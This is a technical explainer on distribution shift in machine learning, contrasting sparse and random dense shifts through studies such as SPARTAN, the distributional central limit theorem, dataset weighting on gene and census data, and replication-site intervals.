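SPARTAN is a transformer, a type of neural network that normally lets information about every object influence the prediction for every other. SPARTAN learns to switch these connections on or off at each moment. For example, two billiard balls need a connection only when they are about to collide. Training removes as many connections as possible while keeping the prediction error no higher than that of a fully connected model.

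The training data come from environments with different rules, such as stronger gravity. SPARTAN learns a vector of numbers for each altered environment, and the connections from that vector show which objects' behaviour has changed. Training penalises these connections too. To adapt to a new environment, SPARTAN keeps the network fixed and fits a new vector to a few recorded sequences.

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on a version of the video game Pong, on CREATE, a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, and on recordings of real traffic. They compared it with an ordinary transformer and with a model that learns one graph for all moments. Each cell in the table gives the prediction error, followed by the average number of wrong connections in the learned graph.

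| Environment | SPARTAN | Ordinary transformer | Fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.60 / 1.51 | 8.83 / 6.37 | 11.36 / 5.42 |
| CREATE | 246.6 / 1.17 | 265.5 / 6.29 | 277.4 / 8.77 |
| Traffic | 0.52 / 6.84 | 0.51 / 10.6 | – |

SPARTAN's graphs were much closer to the correct ones, with no real loss of predictive accuracy. For traffic, the correct graphs were based on human judgements about which vehicles mattered to the driver, and Lei and colleagues describe these judgements as subjective.

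Each model then received five sequences from an altered version of one of the two simulations. SPARTAN had the lowest errors after adapting. In environments used in training, it often did as well as if it had been given the environment's identity. It also did best with new combinations of changes from training in Pong and with different numbers of objects in CREATE.

Sparsity may not explain all of this advantage. The ordinary transformer adapted by adjusting its weights, while SPARTAN fitted only one vector, which is easier with five sequences. The fixed-graph model also fitted a vector and still did worse, but its predictions were less accurate to begin with. A transformer with the same kind of vector and no penalty on connections would be a cleaner comparison.

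Fitting only one vector also limits what SPARTAN can adapt to. If a ball starts to teleport, there may be no vector that produces this behaviour, and retraining the whole network would eventually work better. SPARTAN also relies on another system to divide the scene into objects. In the simulations, Lei and colleagues supplied the correct outlines.

### When the changes are not sparse

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), by Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, presents the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis as a principle. In a paper with Perry the same year, they described it as a hypothesis about causal systems, "not a fact", and acknowledged that it is hard to verify.

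An analyst who knows the causal graph can check the hypothesis by counting the mechanisms that changed. Without the graph, the check is partly circular, because the analyst uses the Mechanism Shift Score to choose the graph with the lowest count. The count still provides some evidence, because if all three mechanisms in the shop had changed, every candidate graph would have a score of 3. A score of 1 would therefore show that not all three had changed, provided the tests were accurate.

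Weak tests can make a dense shift look sparse because they miss small changes. Perry and colleagues point out that this can help to find the causal graph. If every mechanism changes but only a few changes are large enough to detect, those few can still reveal the causal direction, whereas perfect tests would detect a change in every mechanism. The low count would then include only the large changes.

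Unmeasured causes create the opposite error. In the earlier example of a shop that doesn't record region, one change in the mix of customers can look like changes in two mechanisms, payment and delivery time. The theory allows for a hidden cause that is the same for everyone in an environment, such as a national law, but not for one that differs between customers. Perry and colleagues suggest that sparsity depends on the level of description. The laws of physics never shift, while every mechanism in a very simplified model may shift because many causes are missing. They expect sparse shifts somewhere between these two levels. Recording region would make the shop's shift sparse again. When the missing cause can't be recorded, the hidden-factor methods try to infer it.

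Time can have a similar effect. Switching off a gene may affect only one pathway at first, but feedback spreads the effect to others, and in many experiments researchers measure the cells hours or days later. Lopez and colleagues consider this an important limitation of their model, and suggest that measuring cells at several times could separate direct effects from later ones.

Most evidence that these methods recover the right factors comes from simulations, because researchers need to know the true factors to check this. On real cells, Lopez and colleagues could test only the predictions, and any representation that transfers well would improve those, even if its factors aren't the true causes. The benefit of a sparsity penalty may also depend on the rest of the training. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined several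 causal constraints with different training tasks, such as reconstructing an image or filling in hidden parts of it. On the CausalVerse benchmark, how well a constraint worked depended strongly on the training task.

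## Dense shifts, and which kind real data show

The methods described so far rely on something that stays fixed between source and target, such as the features outside the shift set or most of the causal mechanisms. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2025) studies the case where nothing stays exactly fixed.

They call a shift sparse if it affects only part of the system that generates the data, however strongly. Ordinary covariate shift is therefore sparse even if all 100 inputs in a table change, because the label's relation to the inputs stays the same. That shift would be dense if we counted changed features, as earlier sections did. Their definition is closer to counting changed mechanisms, as in the example of the dimmed factory lamp.

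A dense shift, in their sense, comes from many small changes that together affect every part of the distribution. Their example is a replication study in which several teams follow the same protocol, but each deviates from it in small, unintended ways. Treating such deviations as random is less pessimistic than assuming the worst case. In the earlier linear example, a dense shift with random signs typically changed the equal-weight score a tenth as much as the worst shift of the same length.

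### A model of random dense shift

Jeong and Rothenhäusler start from the target distribution and create each source by perturbing it:

1. Cut the space of possible examples, features and label together, into m bins of equal probability.
2. Draw a random positive weight W for each bin, independently of the other bins.
3. Multiply each bin's probability by its weight, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Within a bin, nothing changes.
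4. Draw the source dataset from the result.

Now take any numerical function φ of an example, such as age or the product of age and income. Its average differs between source and target by

$$\mathbb E_p[\phi]-\mathbb E_q[\phi]=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{W_j}{\bar W}-1\right)\bar\phi_j$$

where W̄ is the average weight and φ̄ⱼ is the target average of φ within bin j. This is a sum of many small, nearly independent terms, so it approximately follows a normal distribution:

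$$\mathbb E_p[\phi]-\mathbb E_q[\phi]\;\approx\;\mathcal N\big(0,\;\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_q(\phi)\big),\qquad \delta^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{m\,\mathbb E[W]^2}$$

Jeong and Rothenhäusler call this result the distributional central limit theorem. The strength of the shift, δ, is the same for every function φ. With 400 bins and weights that have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, δ is 0.5/√400 = 0.025. For age, income and their product, the source and target averages then typically differ by 0.025 of that variable's standard deviation.

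Ordinary sampling error has the same form, with 1/n in place of δ². A shift of 0.025 adds as much error as estimating the average from 1,600 target rows, since 1/√1600 = 0.025. Collecting more rows from the same source doesn't reduce the error from the shift, so even a million source rows estimate a target average no more accurately than 1,600 target rows would. Adding sources with different perturbations can reduce this error.

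The label's relation to the features changes too, because the bins divide the labels as well as the features. For a group A of examples, such as people over 60 with a degree, the average label shifts by a random amount with variance

$$\delta^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_q(y\mid A)}{\Pr_q(A)}$$

A small group contains few bins, so their random weights don't average out. The shift also depends on how much the labels vary within the group. If everyone in the group has the same label, reweighting can't change the average. If the labels are evenly split, it easily can. With δ = 0.025, the typical change in a group's share of positive labels is:

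| Group's share of the population | Labels split 50/50 | Labels split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |

A shift that is barely visible in the overall averages can thus noticeably change the correct predictions for a small group.

### Gene activity in 44 tissues

Perturbations in different data sources may be correlated. For example, data from California may deviate from a national average in much the same way as data from Washington. Under the model, a single correlation for each pair of datasets describes this similarity for every function φ. Suppose we average many unrelated functions over each of two datasets and plot one set of averages against the other. The points should lie around a straight line if the perturbations are strongly correlated and form a shapeless cloud if they aren't.

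Jeong and Rothenhäusler looked for this pattern in data from GTEx, a project that measured gene activity in 44 tissues from 450 donors. They treated each tissue as a dataset and picked 1,000 random pairs of genes. For each pair, they calculated how strongly the two genes' activity varied together in each tissue. One comparison between tissues showed a clear line, with one tissue's values explaining 71 percent of the variance in the other's (an R-squared of 0.708). In another, the R-squared was only 0.017.

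Both results fit the model, because it allows any correlation between datasets. The line could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the same genes work together in both tissues. This would produce a line without any random perturbation, because the plot compares the tissues' values, not their deviations from a common target. Testing whether the deviations from a target tissue follow a normal distribution is a more specific check, and Jeong and Rothenhäusler found that they did when brain cortex was the target.

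### One weight for each dataset

Under this model, it makes sense to give each source dataset a single weight, βₖ, instead of weighting individual examples. Training then minimises the weighted sum of the datasets' average losses. If two sources have independent perturbations and the second has twice the δ of the first, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The remaining variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8 times that of the first source alone, so adding the worse source still helps. If the second source has the same perturbation as the first plus some extra noise, its best weight is zero.

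The perturbations aren't known, but the analyst can estimate the weights from the features. If managers make up 11 percent of one source, 6 percent of another and 10 percent of the target, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 match the target. With many such test functions, no weights match all of them exactly, so Jeong and Rothenhäusler use least squares:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta\ge0,\;\sum_k\beta_k=1}\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\bar\phi_\ell^{\,\text{target}}-\sum_k\beta_k\,\bar\phi_\ell^{\,(k)}\Big)^2$$

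This needs no target labels. Under the model, the same correlations apply to every function, including those that involve the label, so weights that work for the features also work for the label. The test functions should be uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the analyst can transform them if they aren't.

The calculation is a linear regression in which each test function plays the part of a row and each dataset the part of a column. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that the usual significance tests for regression coefficients remain approximately valid. With brain cortex as the target and the 1,000 gene pairs as test functions, they obtained these weights:

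| Source tissue | Weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, frontal cortex | 0.785 | 0.018 |
| Brain, cerebellum | 0.169 | 0.022 |
| Fat, around the organs | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| Fat, under the skin | 0.000 | 0.030 |

These weights reduced the squared mismatch by 51 percent compared with equal weights. The result makes biological sense, but it doesn't show whether the weights improve predictions of an unseen label.

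The mismatch that remains also provides an interval for quantities such as the target's average label:

$$\hat\theta\;\pm\;1.96\;\times\;\text{standard deviation}\;\times\;\sqrt{\text{mean squared mismatch}}$$

When estimating an average, the interval uses the label's standard deviation, and the mismatch is measured in units of each test function's standard deviation. If the label's standard deviation is 0.8 and the typical mismatch is 0.03, the interval is ±0.047. The interval will be too narrow if the relation between the label and the features changed more than the features did.

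To check the model, Jeong and Rothenhäusler plotted the mismatches of the individual test functions. Under a random dense shift, these should follow a normal distribution with no pattern, whereas a few very large ones would suggest a sparse change. They saw no deviation in the tissue data. The quartiles they report fit a normal distribution, but the largest mismatch is 4.1 standard deviations from zero. A value at least that extreme would appear in only about 4 percent of samples of 1,000 normal values.

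### California and Puerto Rico as sources

A census experiment tests the predictions directly. Jeong and Rothenhäusler trained gradient-boosted trees to predict the logarithm of a person's income. They started with data from California and gradually added data from Puerto Rico, whose economy and cost of living are very different. They then tested the model on other US states, with three ways of weighting the training data:

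- Equal weights for all rows.
- Importance weights for individual rows, from a classifier that separates source rows from target rows.
- One weight for each dataset, chosen to match the target's mix of about 500 occupations.

With Texas as the target, adding a little data from Puerto Rico reduced the error under all three methods. As more was added, the error rose with equal weights and with importance weights, but stayed low with dataset weights even when most of the rows came from Puerto Rico. With Washington as the target, adding Puerto Rico data increased the error from the start with equal weights and with importance weights. The dataset weights method gave Puerto Rico a weight close to zero and avoided most of that increase. Results for the other target states resembled those for either Texas or Washington.

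Equal weights fail because a dataset's influence grows with its size. Importance weights can reduce this influence, but they assume that people with the same recorded features have the same expected income everywhere. A worker in Puerto Rico whose features are typical of Texas therefore gets a high weight, even if a Texan with those features would earn much more.

The result supports using dataset weights, but it is weaker evidence that the shift was random, because the economic differences between California and Puerto Rico are large and lasting rather than the sum of many small random differences. A method that can discard a whole unsuitable dataset would help whether or not the shift was random.

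Weighting individual examples is also difficult under a truly random dense shift, because the correct weight changes from bin to bin and depends on the label, which is missing in the target. Weights estimated from the features alone follow random fluctuations in those features, which adds the variance described earlier, and do not correct for the change in the labels. Jeong and Rothenhäusler add that such weights can be undefined if the target contains examples with no counterpart in the source.

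Invariant representations, which are functions of the features whose relation to the label stays fixed, may not exist. The variance formula for a group applies to any group that a representation could define, so the group's average label changes unless the labels within it are certain.

### What changes in real tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in the label's relation to the features were the most common kind, and they argue that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift. This is evidence against assuming covariate shift by default. It doesn't establish that real shifts are dense, because the label's relation to the features also changes under a sparse joint shift, where a single feature may account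 for the whole change.

A change that affects only some kinds of example would be easier to repair, because the analyst could collect new labels only for those examples. Liu and colleagues identify the regions of the feature space where the relation between features and label changed most. Their software package, *WhyShift* on PyPI, includes tools for finding such regions and for dividing a loss of accuracy among its causes.

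However, some region always has the largest change, even when the shift is dense. Suppose a random dense shift with δ = 0.025 occurs in a population of 20 equal groups with evenly split labels. Each group's share of positives typically changes by 5.6 percentage points, and the largest of the 20 changes is typically about 12 points, even though the shift isn't concentrated in any group. An analyst can use half of the labelled target data to find a region and the other half to measure its change. If the measured change is large in that region and close to zero elsewhere, the shift is concentrated there.

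*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) provides a second collection of natural shifts, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as health, finance and education. For each task, they trained models on some groups and tested them on others, such as patients with a different type of insurance. The best tuned tree model's accuracy fell least, by 1.3 percentage points, when predicting income in a new region, and most, by 34.5 points, when predicting students' answers at new schools. Nastl and Hardt improved target accuracy on the new-schools task by leaving out the skill being tested, so a few features may account for much of this loss.

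These figures don't measure how often shifts are harmful, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant change in accuracy. They state that nearly all real shifts are an unknown mixture of changes in the features, the label frequencies and the relation between them. Across the tasks and 19 methods, accuracy on the source groups and the change in label frequencies together explained 99 percent of the variance in target accuracy. Label frequencies can also change because the features changed or because the same features now lead to different labels, so this result does not establish label shift. Methods designed for changes in label frequencies did not remove the association.

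Some of these shifts could meet the definition of sparse trivially. If a table records insurance type, and the source and target have no types in common, the shift counts as a sparse covariate shift with insurance type as the shift set, because there is no type on which to compare the two.

### Evidence from replication studies

Replication projects are the closest natural match to the random model. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated experiments in psychology and related fields. For each pair of sites, they predicted the effect measured at the second site using the full data from the first but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education, from the second.

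Adjusting for those characteristics produced 95 percent prediction intervals that contained the second site's result less than 95 percent of the time, so covariate shift was not the whole explanation. Sometimes they contained it less often than intervals that ignored the shift. The adjustment also didn't reliably bring the estimates closer to that result. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes by Lu and colleagues, in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the differences between sites.

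They then compared how much the participants' characteristics changed with how much the outcome changed in ways those characteristics couldn't explain, measuring both in standard deviations. The unexplained change in the outcome was usually smaller, and it tended to be larger when the characteristics changed more. The random model predicts this, because one perturbation strength governs both changes. Without scaling by standard deviations, the pattern was unclear or led to much wider intervals.

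Jin and colleagues use the pattern to construct intervals for a new site. They first adjust the estimate for the participants' characteristics. If those characteristics differ between the sites by 0.1 standard deviations on average, they assume that the unexplained part of the outcome differs by at most 0.1 of its own standard deviation. For most hypotheses, these intervals contained the new site's result at least 95 percent of the time and were much narrower than intervals based on the worst possible shift.

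The random model alone doesn't guarantee this coverage. With many characteristics, the model allows the ratio of the two changes to vary as much as a standard normal variable, which lies between −1 and 1 only 68 percent of the time. The intervals worked because the unexplained changes in these projects were usually smaller than the model allows. With data from earlier experiments at the same sites, the analyst can estimate the range of the ratio instead of assuming it.

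The sites in these projects were trying to run the same experiment, so the differences between them were likely to be small and accidental. Jin and colleagues warn that the random model may not suit a study of university students followed by one of middle-aged adults. Most deployed models face a change more like that one, since a company entering a new market doesn't try to keep its customers the same.

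### Sparse and dense at once

A hospital that specialises in older patients may differ from others in its age mix and also in many small ways that nobody planned. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, combine the two kinds of shift in one density ratio:

$$\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}=w(x_{\mathcal D})\,\frac{W_j}{\bar W}\quad\text{for an example in bin } j$$

The first factor depends only on a subset 𝒟 of the features, so it is the ratio of a sparse covariate shift if 𝒟 is small. The second is the random dense factor. Only the sparse shift remains if every W equals 1, and only the dense shift remains if 𝒟 is empty.

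Their method reweights the source for the first factor and reduces the effect of the second by pooling data. Suppose only the dense factor is present, and the aim is to estimate the target's average label. A model Q trained on source data predicts the label from the features. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\overline{(y-Q)}_{\text{source}}+\alpha\,\overline{Q}_{\text{source}}+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{Q}_{\text{target}}$$

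where the bars are averages and α is the weight on the source's predictions. The target's features are more relevant, but their average is noisy if there are few target rows. If Q is accurate, minimising the variance gives

$$\alpha=\frac{1/n_t}{1/n_s+1/n_t+\delta^2}$$

for n_s source rows and n_t target rows. With 10,000 source rows, 100 target rows and δ = 0.025, the best α is 0.93. With 10,000 target rows, it falls to 0.12. Jin and Rothenhäusler prove that under a purely random shift, this kind of pooling with the best α has a variance no larger than that of weights that balance the features exactly.

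They tested the methods on three real datasets from multiple sites, including one of the replication projects and census data with Oregon as a target. Their estimates had lower errors than those of methods that assume covariate shift. Where the covariate-shift intervals contained the true value too rarely, theirs contained it more often. They expected a different kind of shift in each dataset, so the hybrid approach doesn't seem to depend on the random model being exactly right. But the analyst must estimate which features belong to 𝒟, and a mistake either leaves a systematic shift uncorrected or fits weights to noise.

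### Telling the two kinds apart

Comparing samples of different sizes can help show whether a shift is sparse or dense. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 independent features, and the analyst flags any that pass the earlier Bonferroni threshold of 4.06 standard errors. The table below shows the expected number of flagged features for a sparse shift, in which one feature moves by half a standard deviation, and for a random dense shift with δ = 0.025.

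| Rows in each sample | Sparse shift | Dense shift |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 131 |
| 2,000,000 | 1 | 871 |

If the list of shifted features keeps growing as data accumulate, the shift is probably dense. But correlated features can also make the list grow under a sparse shift, as when card payments followed region. So the analyst should also reweight the source data to match the target on the few features that moved most, then check whether the other features match. If they do, a sparse covariate shift describes the features reasonably well. If small differences remain in nearly all of the others, the analyst can plot these differences in standard deviations and compare them with a normal distribution, as Jeong and Rothenhäusler do.

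The plot can't rule out a simple cause hidden by the choice of recorded columns, such as the earlier shift in one feature that a rotation spread over 100. If the axes were chosen randomly, those 100 small shifts would look like draws from a normal distribution, as they would under a random dense shift with δ = 0.2. Averages of products of features could distinguish the two, because a random dense shift also changes the correlations between features, while moving one feature's average does not. A second target sample also helps, because a lasting cause would shift the data in the same direction again, while a new random perturbation would not.

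None of these checks can detect a change in the labels that leaves the features unchanged, and a small labelled sample may not be enough to detect it either. In a group with 5 percent of the population, the dense shift above typically changes the share of positives by 5.6 points. A random sample of 200 labelled target rows contains about ten people from that group, so the estimated share has a standard error of 16 points. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the change would take about 320 people from the group, or 6,400 labelled rows in total.
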